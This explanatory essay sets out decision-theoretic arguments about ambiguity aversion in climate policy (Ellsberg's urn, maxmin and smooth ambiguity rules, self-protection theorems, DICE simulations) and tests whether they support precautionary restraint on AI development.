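# Where the climate precedent for precaution under ambiguity fails for AI

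## The climate argument and its extension to AI

Some climate economists argue that scientists' disagreement about how far the planet will warm is itself a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions more. Their argument concerns ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, in which the evidence does not fix a single probability for each outcome. A roulette wheel involves risk but no ambiguity, because anyone can work out the odds. The warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide is ambiguous, because credible research groups have published different odds for it. People who worry about advanced AI have begun to reason in a similar way, since there is no agreed probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. Whether the climate reasoning applies to AI depends on its assumptions about the climate.

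### Ellsberg's urn

The case for treating ambiguity as special goes back to a thought experiment by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person must make two choices between bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, and every bet has the same prize. The first choice is between bet A, which pays if the ball is red, and bet B, which pays if it is black. The second is between bet C, which pays if it is red or yellow, and bet D, which pays if it is black or yellow. Most people choose A and D.

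No single set of probabilities is consistent with both choices. Choosing A over B implies that black is less likely than red, so black's probability must be below one third. Bet D pays with a probability of exactly two thirds, and bet C pays with a probability of one third plus the probability of yellow. Choosing D over C therefore implies that yellow's probability is below one third, so black's must be above one third.

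This pair of choices also violates an axiom of expected utility, the standard theory, which ranks options by the probability-weighted average of how good their outcomes are. Under the "sure-thing principle" in Leonard Savage's version of the theory, a preference between two options should depend only on the cases where they pay differently. Bets C and D are A and B with a prize for yellow added to both, so the yellow balls should not affect the preference. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes people who choose this way as acting conservatively. They act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they do not expect it to happen.

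Dietz, Heal and Millner (2010), in *Ambiguity is another reason to mitigate climate change*, a column for VoxEU, cite a 1974 experiment in which people often kept to their choices even after the experimenters explained how those choices violated Savage's axiom. They take this as some support for ambiguity aversion as a standard for policy, but the support is weak because people can be stubborn about errors. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, rely much less on the urn example. They grant that its symmetry is artificial and that obeying Savage's axiom there is perfectly rational. Their case rests on the poor quality of information in problems like climate change, where choosing a single probability means acting as if we knew more than we do.

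Not everyone dislikes ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets, only one of which paid out with a known probability. On average, they were mildly averse to ambiguity. A rule that weights the worst and best cases separately better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of the subjects, while a single fixed set of probabilities better explained those of 44.8 percent. A government that adopts ambiguity aversion can therefore hardly claim to be only carrying out its citizens' known preferences, and has to defend the attitude as a good way to make policy.

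### Two decision rules

Broadly, ambiguity aversion means preferring options whose expected value varies less across the model set, which is the set of probability models the decision-maker does not rule out. Two rules turn this attitude into a ranking of options.

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, ranks each option by its expected utility under the least favourable model in the set:

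$$V(a) = \min_{m \in M} EU_m(a)$$

Here $a$ is the option, $M$ is the model set, and $EU_m(a)$ is the expected utility of the option if model $m$ is right. In Ellsberg's case the model set contains every possible mix of black and yellow balls. Bet A wins with probability one third under every mix, while bet B cannot win if the urn holds no black balls. Bet D wins with probability two thirds under every mix, while bet C's probability falls to one third if there are no yellow balls. The rule picks A and D, as most people do. The drawback is that a single extreme model in the set can determine the ranking, because the formula does not account for how plausible each model is.

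The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, keeps track of plausibility. It gives each model a subjective weight $\mu_m$ and passes each expected utility through a function $\varphi$ before averaging:

$$V(a) = \sum_{m} \mu_m \, \varphi\big(EU_m(a)\big)$$

The shape of $\varphi$ determines the attitude to ambiguity. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) explains that a straight line gives ordinary expected utility, a curve that flattens as it rises (a concave one) gives ambiguity aversion, and a curve that steepens gives a preference for ambiguity. In the paper's examples, the substantial departures from expected utility involve large stakes, as do both climate and AI policy.

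A concave $\varphi$ has the same effect as shifting weight towards the bad models. When the decision-maker considers a small change in policy, each model counts with an adjusted weight

$$\hat\mu_m = \frac{\mu_m \, \varphi'(EU_m)}{\sum_n \mu_n \, \varphi'(EU_n)}$$

where $\varphi'$ is the slope of the curve. Suppose a policy has an expected utility of 4 under one model and 1 under another, the two have equal weight, and $\varphi$ is the square root. The slope at 1 is twice the slope at 4, so the worse model's weight rises from one half to two thirds. A more sharply curved $\varphi$ would raise it further, and in the limit the worst model takes all the weight, as it does under maxmin.

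### The climate argument in five steps

Abatement means cutting greenhouse gas emissions below what they would otherwise be. Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, which means its harm depends on the accumulated amount, not on the current year's emissions. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in mean surface temperature when atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. An integrated assessment model combines a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. In the best known, William Nordhaus's DICE, economic output produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming lowers output. The damage function is the assumed relation between warming and output.

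For years economists who used such models argued mainly about how to weigh present costs against benefits decades away. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government called for immediate, rapid emissions cuts, while Nordhaus favoured a gradual start. Ambiguity gave advocates of rapid cuts a separate argument. Dietz, Heal and Millner explained it informally in their column, and *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2013) formalised it with the smooth ambiguity model. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

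1. Several credible models exist. The VoxEU column shows twenty published probability distributions for climate sensitivity. All are wide, with a long tail of low-probability, high-temperature outcomes, and some pairs lie far apart.
2. None of the models has a privileged weight. A forecaster can combine election polls because the polls are roughly independent and each pollster has a track record. Climate estimates share data and assumptions in ways that Heal and Millner think nobody can disentangle. Millner and colleagues add that scientists have already used the historical temperature record to produce the estimates, so it cannot serve again to judge between them. Any weights are therefore subjective, and for want of a better choice they give each distribution one twentieth.
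3. Emission cuts help most where the models are worst. If the climate is very sensitive, warming does more damage, and each tonne of abatement prevents more of it.
4. Economists know the cost of cutting better than they know the benefit.
5. So ambiguity aversion supports larger cuts. An ambiguity-averse policymaker gives more weight to the models with bad outcomes, and those are the models in which cuts are worth most.

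To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose we give equal weight to two models, one mild and one severe, and are considering a proposal for an extra cut in emissions.

| | No extra cut | Extra cut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if the mild model is right | 100 | 90 |
| Expected utility if the severe model is right | 40 | 48 |
| Plain average of the two | 70 | 69 |
| Smooth ambiguity value, square-root $\varphi$ | 8.16 | 8.21 |
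| Maxmin value | 40 | 48 |

Ordinary expected utility narrowly rejects the cut, and both ambiguity-averse rules accept it. The extra value that ambiguity aversion gives a precautionary policy is its ambiguity premium. If the cut instead adds 10 under the mild model and takes away 8 under the severe one, expected utility favours it by 71 to 70, and both of the other rules reject it. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours whichever policy narrows the gap between the models, whether or not that policy is abatement. Millner and colleagues prove a general theorem to this effect.

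Premise 4 is not straightforward. The column explicitly assumes away uncertainty about costs as a reasonable shortcut, but Heal and Millner list abatement costs among the things nobody knows, and they regard the economics of climate change as worse understood than the science. The better defence compares the size of the costs with the size of the damages. Millner and colleagues accept that costs are ambiguous too, but they put the very high end of estimates for an ambitious target at about 10 percent of world output, in present value. They compare that with the lasting global catastrophe they expect if climate sensitivity exceeds about 6°C. On this reading, the premise requires only that ambiguity about costs affect total welfare much less than ambiguity about damages does.

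### The same argument for AI

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) treats both AI and climate change as candidates for worst-case reasoning. He observes that some people see in AI an uncertain risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that others see climate change in the same way. He asks whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. He examines the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and defends it for a limited class of cases. Maximin uses no probabilities, whereas maxmin expected utility uses a set of them.

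Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, made the comparison publicly in June 2026. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) contrasts the institutions governments have built for climate change with the voluntary commitments and small institutes that deal with loss of human control over AI. He would treat climate as the urgent certainty and AI as a high-stakes bet on prevention, and he places the burden of proof on those who say everything is fine. He makes a moral appeal and does not specify a set of models or a decision rule.

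Neither writer goes through the five steps. To take the same form as the climate argument, the AI argument would need several credible models of what advanced AI will do, some harmless and some disastrous, with no reason to favor one set of weights on them over another. Restraint, such as a pause in training or limits on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), would have to help most if the disastrous models are right. Its cost would also have to vary much less from model to model than the harm it prevents. If these premises held, ambiguity aversion would support more restraint. Four differences between the two problems cast doubt on them.

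Climate scientists have physical models, whereas AI researchers have no agreed mechanism of catastrophe. This threatens premise 1, that several credible models exist. Climate modellers share the same basic physics and disagree over matters such as how clouds respond to warming, and each group produces a probability distribution for the same quantity, defined the same way. For AI, Chatonsky himself calls the mechanism contested. An account of how humans might lose control of an AI system is not yet a probability model, and both decision rules need an expected utility from every model to rank options. The contrast is one of degree, though, since Heal and Millner describe the economic half of climate policy's integrated assessment models as largely ad hoc.

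Climate harm builds up gradually, but AI harm might come suddenly. Premise 2, on weights, could easily still hold, because a sudden disaster would give little evidence beforehand about which model was right. The difference threatens premise 3, that precaution helps most under the models that predict the worst outcomes. Because warming is gradual, a government that cuts emissions too late or too little still prevents some of the damage. If the models that predict the worst outcomes for AI involve an abrupt loss of control, late or partial restraint might prevent none of the damage, even though premise 3 requires restraint to help most under those models.

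Carbon dioxide accumulates in a stock, and AI risk has no clear equivalent. This difference also bears on premise 3 because it affects whether the benefit of precaution lasts. Avoiding a tonne of emissions leaves less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which helps under every estimate of climate sensitivity, though the size of the benefit varies. A year of restraint in AI might lower the danger permanently, or it might only delay the same danger by a year. If a given restraint reduced the danger under some credible models but not others, an ambiguity-averse policymaker could not assume that more of it would narrow the gap between the models.

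Climate policy has a clear way to reduce risk, which is to cut emissions. DICE represents these cuts as a single number between 0 and 1, the emissions control rate, and economists have estimated what different targets would cost. For AI, people disagree about whether to restrict compute, training runs or the release of finished systems, and the cost of each option includes whatever benefits the restricted systems would have brought. That threatens premise 4, on costs. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Chatonsky, who wants more precaution, thinks the gains in healthcare alone could make this decade the most consequential period of scientific progress in history.

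## Theorems on when ambiguity aversion raises or lowers precaution

Premise 3 of the climate argument, that emission cuts help most where the models are worst, can be stated as an exact mathematical condition. Millner and colleagues prove that a policymaker who becomes more averse to ambiguity will abate more if this condition holds at every level of abatement, and less if the opposite holds. The proof does not depend on the climate and covers any precaution that can be taken in larger or smaller amounts, so it can also be used to test whether greater ambiguity aversion supports more restraint in AI.

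### How ambiguity aversion changes the best policy

Let $a$ be the amount of precaution and $EU_m(a)$ its expected utility if model $m$ is right. Under the smooth ambiguity model, the policymaker picks $a$ to maximise $V(a) = \sum_m \mu_m \varphi(EU_m(a))$. At the best level, $a^*$, a slightly larger or smaller amount makes no difference to $V$, so the derivative is zero:

$$\sum_m \mu_m \, \varphi'\big(EU_m(a^*)\big) \, EU_m'(a^*) = 0$$

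Here $EU_m'$ is the slope of expected utility under model $m$, or what one more unit of precaution is worth if that model is right. Dividing both sides by $\sum_n \mu_n \varphi'(EU_n(a^*))$ makes the coefficients add up to one. They are then the adjusted weights $\hat\mu_m$ introduced earlier, which favour the models with low expected utility:

$$\sum_m \hat\mu_m(a^*) \, EU_m'(a^*) = 0$$

An ambiguity-neutral policymaker solves the same equation with the original weights $\mu_m$. So an ambiguity-averse policymaker makes the same choice as an expected utility maximiser who is more pessimistic about which model is right.

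A more averse policymaker is more pessimistic, in the sense that for any pair of models they give relatively more weight to the worse one. Suppose a second policymaker's curve is $\varphi_2 = f(\varphi_1)$, where $f$ is increasing and concave, which makes the second policymaker more averse than the first. By the chain rule, $\varphi_2' = f'(\varphi_1)\,\varphi_1'$, so the ratio of the second policymaker's adjusted weight to the first's is proportional to $f'(\varphi_1(EU_m))$, which falls as $EU_m$ rises. Millner and colleagues take this result from work by Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger.

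It does not yet tell us what happens to abatement. The adjusted weights depend on $a^*$, and $a^*$ moves when the weights do.

### The anti-comonotonicity condition

Under the theorem, an increase in ambiguity aversion raises the best level of precaution, $a$, if two conditions hold. First, expected utility must be concave in $a$ under every model, so that each extra unit of precaution is worth less than the one before. Second, at every level of $a$, the expected utilities and their slopes must be anti-comonotonic across models, meaning that the lower the expected utility under a model, the more an extra unit of precaution helps. If the expected utilities and slopes instead rise together across models (comonotonicity), an increase in ambiguity aversion lowers the best level of precaution.

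At the level of precaution that a less averse policymaker chooses, the weighted slopes sum to zero. A more averse policymaker shifts weight towards the worse models. Under anti-comonotonicity those models have the higher slopes, so the sum becomes positive (or stays at zero if the slopes are all equal). Because $\varphi$ and every $EU_m$ are concave, $V$ has a single peak, which must lie at a higher level of precaution when the sum is positive.

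Anti-comonotonicity means that if we plot expected utility against abatement, with one curve for each model, the curves get closer together as abatement increases. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, the working paper behind the 2013 article, give a reason to expect this for the climate. If abatement helps most when people are poorest, models that put much weight on high climate sensitivity will have low expected utility and a steep slope. They add that it is an empirical question which condition holds in practice.

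The condition holds everywhere only if the curves never cross, which is a strong restriction. It is quite possible that they do cross, and then the theorem gives no answer, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Diminishing returns are also a doubtful assumption for AI. A pause might achieve almost nothing if it binds all but one leading developer, and a great deal if it binds them all. In that case returns increase over part of the range, and comparing whole policies is safer than reasoning from slopes.

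### Two models of the climate

Millner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example. Under an "insensitive" model, emissions do not affect the climate. Under a "sensitive" model they do, and the climate ends up in either a low-damage or a high-damage state. Abatement raises the probability $\pi(a)$ of the low-damage state. Utility starts at $u_0$ and drops by $d_L$ in the low-damage state or by $d_H$ in the high-damage one. Abatement has a utility cost $\Lambda(a)$, which is the same whichever model is right. The expected utilities are

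$$EU_{\text{insensitive}} = u_0 - \Lambda(a)$$

$$EU_{\text{sensitive}} = u_0 - \Lambda(a) - d_H + \pi(a)(d_H - d_L)$$

The sensitive model has the lower expected utility, because it includes climate damage, and its expected utility has the higher slope in abatement. Under the insensitive model, an extra unit of abatement only adds a cost, $-\Lambda'(a)$, whereas under the sensitive model it also brings a benefit of $\pi'(a)(d_H - d_L)$. With diminishing returns to abatement and rising marginal costs, both conditions hold and ambiguity aversion raises abatement.

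The first-order condition also limits how far it can go. In this example it reduces to

$$\Lambda'(a^*) = \hat\mu_{\text{sensitive}} \, \pi'(a^*)(d_H - d_L)$$

The adjusted weight cannot exceed one, so a policymaker who starts with equal weights can at most double the weight on the benefit of abatement, however averse to ambiguity they are. One who gives the sensitive model a weight of 10 percent could multiply that weight by up to ten. Ambiguity aversion therefore has the most room to change policy when the policymaker takes the sensitive model seriously but thinks it unlikely.

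In an AI version of the example, advanced AI is harmless under one model, and under the other it may cause a disaster that restraint makes less likely. The conclusion follows if the losses from restraint are the same under both models, but that is questionable. The systems most capable of causing a disaster may also do the most good, in which case restraint sacrifices more under the dangerous model. The slopes keep their order only if the marginal benefit of lower risk is larger than this extra loss.

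The order of the expected utilities could change too. Suppose AI remains a modest technology under one model, with a certain utility of 100. Under the other, it transforms the economy, with an 80 percent chance of a utility of 150 and a 20 percent chance of 0. The second model includes all the danger, but its expected utility is 120, higher than the first model's. An ambiguity-averse policymaker would therefore shift weight away from the second model, and would favour less restraint if restraint helps only under that model. Climate policy has no real counterpart, since nobody expects a highly sensitive climate to come with an economic boom.

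The 2010 working paper contains another example, which the published article omits, and its conclusion appears to be wrong. Here there is a continuous range of models. Each unit of abatement costs $b_2$ and removes a fraction $b_1$ of climate damage. The paper's rule is that ambiguity aversion raises abatement if the expected benefit of abatement exceeds its cost. Maximising the objective the paper states gives

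$$a^* = \frac{1}{b_1} - \frac{b_1 \bar{x} + b_2}{A \, b_1^2 \left[\sigma^2 + (1+\xi)\,\sigma_0^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average effect of climate change on consumption (a negative number), $A$ is risk aversion and $\xi$ is ambiguity aversion. The variance of damage within each model is $\sigma^2$, and the variance of the models' means is $\sigma_0^2$. This has the opposite sign to the paper's formula. When $a = 1/b_1$, abatement removes all the damage and the models no longer disagree. A larger $\xi$ shrinks the fraction on the right and so moves the best policy towards that point.

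If costs exceed expected benefits, the best level of abatement lies below $1/b_1$ and ambiguity aversion raises it. If benefits exceed costs, the best level lies above $1/b_1$, where, in the formula, extra abatement turns damage into gains, and ambiguity aversion lowers it. So even the corrected example supports the climate argument over the range that makes physical sense. It does so because abatement removes the same fraction of the damage under every model, not because abatement passes a benefit-cost test.

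### Lowering the size of a loss or its probability

Insurance economists have studied the same question for households. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, effort that lowers the size of a loss, from self-protection, effort that lowers its probability. Exercise in youth can be either, since it may make a later heart attack less severe or less likely.

*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) finds that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance but tends to lower self-protection. The model has a single period, so a person pays for the effort out of the same wealth that the loss would reduce. The person is unsure only about the probability of one state. The central lemma is again the anti-comonotonicity condition, but it has to hold only at the effort level an ambiguity-neutral person would choose.

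Self-insurance, which is effort to reduce the size of a loss, easily meets the condition. It helps only if the loss happens, so it is most valuable under the models that make the loss most likely, and those models also have the lowest expected utility. The result requires only that wealth in the insured state be below the certainty equivalent of the other states taken together, which is the sure amount the person would value as much as facing those states.

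Self-protection is harder. Take a person with wealth $w$ who may lose $L$, and let $p_m(e)$ be the probability of the loss under model $m$ after an effort that costs $e$. The slope is

$$EU_m'(e) = -p_m'(e)\big[u(w-e) - u(w-L-e)\big] - \big[p_m(e)\,u'(w-L-e) + (1-p_m(e))\,u'(w-e)\big]$$

The first term is the benefit, which is the fall in probability times the utility at stake. The second is the cost, which is the value of the money spent, averaged over the cases with and without the loss.

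Suppose effort lowers the probability of loss by the same number of percentage points under every model. The benefit is then the same under every model, but the cost is higher under the more dangerous ones, because money matters more to someone who has just lost most of what they had. If utility is the logarithm of wealth and the loss takes a person from 100 to 20, a dollar is worth five times as much after the loss as before. If a dollar without the loss counts as 1, a dollar spent on effort costs 1.8 on average under a model with a 20 percent chance of loss, and 1.04 under a model with a 1 percent chance. The more dangerous model therefore has the lower slope, so an ambiguity-averse person makes less effort.

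With more than two possible levels of wealth, Alary and colleagues need two further conditions to show that ambiguity aversion lowers effort. People must become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer, and wealth in the bad state must be below the "precautionary equivalent", the level at which an extra dollar is worth as much as it is on average in the other states. If the loss is milder and leaves wealth between the precautionary and the certainty equivalents, ambiguity aversion raises effort. If effort lowers the probability of loss by fewer percentage points under the more dangerous models, ambiguity aversion also reduces the perceived benefit of effort, which strengthens the negative result for severe losses.

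Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, reached the opposite conclusion, that ambiguity aversion raises both kinds of effort. Snow assumes two states and that effort lowers the probability of loss by the same proportion under every probability model the decision-maker considers. Effort therefore removes more percentage points of risk under the more dangerous models. For example, halving a 20 percent risk removes ten percentage points, while halving a 1 percent risk removes half a point.

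It is not obvious that this outweighs the higher cost of effort there, but Alary and colleagues sketch a proof that it does. If $p_m(e) = k_m \, p(e)$, where a larger $k_m$ means a more dangerous model, then the slope takes the form

$$EU_m'(e) = k_m B(e) - u'(w-e)$$

where $B(e)$ collects the benefit of effort and the extra cost of having spent money when the loss happens. At the ambiguity-neutral optimum the average slope is zero, so the average $k_m$ times $B$ equals $u'(w-e)$, which is positive. $B$ must therefore be positive as well, and the slope rises with $k_m$. The two papers do not contradict each other, since they make different assumptions about how effort works. *Comparative ambiguity aversion and downside ambiguity aversion* cautions that Snow's results need not hold when there are more than two states.

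*The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) moves prevention to a period before the possible loss. People often act to prevent a loss long before they learn whether they needed to, as when they exercise to avoid a heart attack. In this setup, the person pays for prevention out of first-period wealth, which the loss cannot affect, so the cost of effort is the same under every probability model and only the benefit varies.

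Berger needs one extra condition, "ambiguity prudence", which means that a person's absolute ambiguity aversion does not increase as expected utility rises. Effort today gives up something certain to improve an ambiguous future. A person with strictly decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion values even a uniform improvement to that future more than an ambiguity-neutral person does, while a person with constant absolute ambiguity aversion values it the same as the ambiguity-neutral person.

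For a severe loss that still leaves the person some wealth, the effect of ambiguity aversion on self-protection is as follows.

| How effort lowers the probability of the loss | Effort and loss in the same period | Effort one period earlier, with ambiguity prudence |
|---|---|---|
| By the same proportion under every model | More effort | More effort |
| By the same number of percentage points under every model | Less effort | More effort, or no change if absolute ambiguity aversion is constant |
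| By fewer points under the more dangerous models | Less effort | No general result |

Berger considers the bottom row implausible and thinks that effort naturally reduces ambiguity in many situations. That seems right for exercise but is much less clear for AI, where a year's pause might let researchers solve a moderately hard safety problem but make no difference to a very hard one.

### Precaution against a total loss

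If an AI catastrophe would be a total loss, precaution can only make it less likely, which is self-protection, because no effort can shrink a loss that is total by definition. A refuge that kept some people alive would count as self-insurance, but only because the loss would no longer be total. Emission cuts are closer to self-insurance, since emitting less carbon dioxide reduces warming and damage even if the climate turns out to be very sensitive.

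This makes the AI case look weaker, because the theorem for self-insurance is more favourable, but the distinction between self-insurance and self-protection matters less than it seems to. In the example with the sensitive and insensitive climates, abatement is formally self-protection, because it changes the probability of the high-damage state and not the damage in that state. It still satisfies the condition, because it lowers the risk in the sensitive model, and in the insensitive model the risk is zero at every level of abatement. Alary and colleagues suggest that the distinction may be harder to maintain under ambiguity.

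A total loss also removes the reason for their negative result. That result depends on money being especially valuable after the loss, and money is of no use to people who are dead. In the standard model of fatal risk, as Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey set it out, a person has one utility function for wealth if they survive and another if they die. The second is zero at every level of wealth if the person does not care about leaving a bequest. The slope becomes

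$$EU_m'(e) = -p_m'(e)\,u(w-e) - (1-p_m(e))\,u'(w-e)$$

The cost of effort now counts only if the person survives, so it is lower under the more dangerous models. A dollar of effort has an expected cost of 80 cents under a model with a 20 percent risk of death and 99 cents under one with a 1 percent risk. If effort lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points under both, the more dangerous model has the higher slope. Ambiguity aversion then raises self-protection, the reverse of what Alary and colleagues find for a severe loss that people survive.

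Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. In *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, Treich (2010) studies how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. He finds that ambiguity aversion raises this amount if an extra dollar is worth more to people alive than dead. His numerical example suggests that the increase is too small to justify the large premium that environmental regulators appear to place on ambiguous risks. For self-protection, he finds that ambiguity aversion lowers the marginal cost of effort but may also lower its marginal benefit, so the total effect is unclear.

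AI restraint would probably impose its costs early, by slowing growth and delaying medical advances in the years before any catastrophe. People would then bear those costs whether or not the catastrophe followed, as in Berger's model, and the dead-anyway effect would largely disappear. Under either timing, the cost effect behind the negative result is absent when the loss is total. It would return if an AI disaster left many survivors in poverty while they were still paying for the precautions.

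For a total loss, whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers precaution depends mainly on whether restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe by more percentage points under the models where that probability is highest, and on whether the cost of restraint varies across models. Evidence about how well particular measures work therefore matters more for this question than the size of the stakes.

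### Three cases with a loss of 100

An invented example shows how much these two conditions matter. In it, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, two models have equal weight, and the cost of acting is added to any loss.

- **Case 1.** Acting costs 5. It cuts the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent under a dangerous model, while under a benign model the risk stays at 1 percent.
- **Case 2.** Acting costs 5. It cuts the risk from 15 percent to 2 percent under a moderate model, while under a severe model the risk stays at 20 percent.
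- **Case 3.** Acting cuts the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent under both models, but it costs 2 under a cheap model and 20 under an expensive one.

| | Better model | Worse model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, do nothing | −1 | −20 | −10.5 |
| Case 1, act | −6 | −10 | −8 |
| Case 2, do nothing | −15 | −20 | −17.5 |
| Case 2, act | −7 | −25 | −16 |
| Case 3, do nothing | −20 | −20 | −20 |
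| Case 3, act | −7 | −25 | −16 |

Ordinary expected utility favours acting in every case. Maxmin expected utility, which counts only the worse model, favours acting in Case 1 but inaction in Cases 2 and 3.

Case 1 has the structure of the climate argument. Acting does the most good under the dangerous model and narrows the gap between the models from 19 to 4. Premise 3 fails in Case 2. Acting helps only under the model that was already safer, and widens the gap from 5 to 18. Premise 4 fails in Case 3. The danger is the same under both models, and all of the ambiguity comes from the precaution itself.

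Maxmin is an extreme rule, and milder ambiguity aversion does not reverse the decision in Cases 2 and 3. The square-root version of the smooth model averages the square roots of the figures, after 100 is added to each so that none is negative, and squares the result to return to the original units. Acting is then worth 2.74 in Case 1, compared with 2.5 for someone neutral towards ambiguity. It is worth 1.28 instead of 1.5 in Case 2, and 3.76 instead of 4 in Case 3. The ambiguity premium is positive in Case 1 and negative in the other two, but too small to change any of the choices.

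In Case 2, acting gains 8 under the moderate model and loses 5 under the severe one, so it remains worthwhile until a pessimistic policymaker's weight on the severe model reaches 8/13, or about 62 percent. In Case 3, acting remains worthwhile until the weight on the expensive model reaches 13/18, or about 72 percent. A critic of AI restraint who relies on either case must therefore assume that the policymaker is fairly strongly ambiguity averse. An advocate of restraint who relies on ambiguity aversion needs evidence that the world resembles Case 1.

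Uncertainty about cost does not always count against acting. Suppose that in Case 1 the precaution still costs 5 under the dangerous model but costs 15 under the benign one, perhaps because restraint would hold back a safe technology. Acting now lowers the average from −10.5 to −13, so a policymaker who maximizes expected utility would reject the precaution. A policymaker who follows maxmin would still take it, because it improves the worst outcome from −20 to −16. Ambiguity about costs changes the maxmin choice only when the precaution could leave people worse off than they would be under the worst model without it.

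### A model in which nothing helps

Maxmin has a further problem if the model set includes a model in which catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does. Under that model, doing nothing has an expected utility of −100, and acting at a cost of $c$ has an expected utility of $-100 - c$. No other model can be worse, so maxmin rejects every precaution with a positive cost. It would reject the precaution in Case 1, even though acting halves the expected loss under the dangerous model.

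Adding the hopeless model is less likely to reverse the decision under rules that use weights. With ordinary expected utility, adding it to Case 1 reverses the decision only if its weight is more than one third. The smooth model gives it more influence than its weight alone would, but for any fixed degree of ambiguity aversion, a small enough weight leaves the decision unchanged. An advocate of AI precaution who uses maxmin therefore has to argue that the hopeless model does not belong in the set, an odd position for someone who wants policymakers to take the worst possibilities seriously.

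This difficulty does not arise in the climate models used in the argument, because emission cuts reduce the damage even when climate sensitivity is high. For AI, the set should arguably include a model in which it does arise, such as one where developers somewhere will always evade the restrictions and the systems they build are certain to be fatal.

The calculation assumes that the cost still matters when everyone dies. If it does not, as in the model of fatal risk without a bequest, then acting and doing nothing are equally bad under the hopeless model. Maxmin then ranks every option equally, and a policymaker could break the tie by looking at the remaining models, though the rule does not require this. But if people pay for the precaution before the catastrophe, maxmin favors doing nothing, because acting makes the years they have left worse.

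## What climate simulations find when ambiguity is added

When their conditions hold, the theorems show which way ambiguity aversion shifts the best policy, but not how far. To estimate the size of the shift, economists add ambiguity to integrated assessment models and compare a policymaker who dislikes it with one who is neutral. In most of these simulations, ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for cutting emissions. The effect ranges from negligible to more than doubling the value of a policy, depending largely on how much damage the modeller assumes at high temperatures.

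### Twenty estimates of climate sensitivity

Millner and colleagues ran DICE with their twenty equally weighted distributions for climate sensitivity. They compared two fixed emission paths taken from Nordhaus rather than searching for the best policy. One path is business as usual, and the other aims to limit atmospheric carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million (ppm), twice the preindustrial level. For each path, they calculated the constant level of consumption per person that would give the same welfare as the simulated future. They then calculated the percentage by which the 560 ppm path raises this consumption above the business-as-usual level.

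The coefficient $\xi$ measures ambiguity aversion. It is zero for a neutral policymaker, and experiments suggest that values of about 5 to 10 are plausible. In the 2010 working paper, Millner and colleagues find that the 560 ppm path is worth 0.63 percent of consumption when $\xi$ is 0 and 0.76 percent when it is 50. These figures assume DICE's standard damage function, a low discount rate and permanent ambiguity. Because the relation is nearly linear, a coefficient of 10 would add only about 0.03 percentage points. The 2013 article also reports a small and roughly linear effect, but its text does not repeat the figures.

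The working paper's stricter path, which aims for 420 ppm, is worth 0.09 percent of consumption to an ambiguity-neutral policymaker and 0.25 percent when $\xi$ is 50. Ambiguity aversion almost triples this policy's small value, but even the most averse policymaker in the exercise prefers 560 ppm. In the 2013 article, the 560 ppm path beats business as usual without any ambiguity aversion, for both discount rates and both damage functions. Ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for a policy that is already better on expected utility, but it never reverses a choice in the simulations.

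To explain why the effect is so small, Millner and colleagues use a formula for the discount rate that a government should apply to future consumption when growth is ambiguous:

$$\rho = \delta + \eta g - \frac{\eta^2}{2}(\sigma^2 + \sigma_0^2) - \frac{\xi}{2}\,|1-\eta^2|\,\sigma_0^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which the government discounts future wellbeing only because it comes later, $g$ is average growth in consumption, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. The variance of growth within each model is $\sigma^2$, and the variance of mean growth across models is $\sigma_0^2$. Only the last term involves ambiguity aversion. A lower discount rate makes distant climate damage count for more today.

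In the runs with DICE's damage function, these variances are less than a millionth of average growth. If growth is 2 percent, $\eta$ is 2 and $\xi$ is 10, the second term adds 4 percentage points to the discount rate and the last term subtracts at most 0.00003. The models produce widely different temperatures, but DICE converts them into such small differences in consumption that ambiguity aversion barely changes the discount rate.

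### Weitzman's steep damages

In DICE's standard damage function, 2.5°C of warming costs 1.7 percent of output and 5°C costs 6.5 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman considered the second figure remarkably low, and he proposed a function that agrees with DICE at 2.5°C but rises much faster afterwards. The share of output lost at a warming of $T$ is

$$D(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + (0.049\,T)^2 + (0.16\,T)^{6.75}}$$

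The last term is tiny at low temperatures and takes over at high ones. Damage is 9 percent of output at 4°C and 25 percent at 5°C, according to Millner and colleagues. (The coefficients shown here are rounded and give slightly less.)

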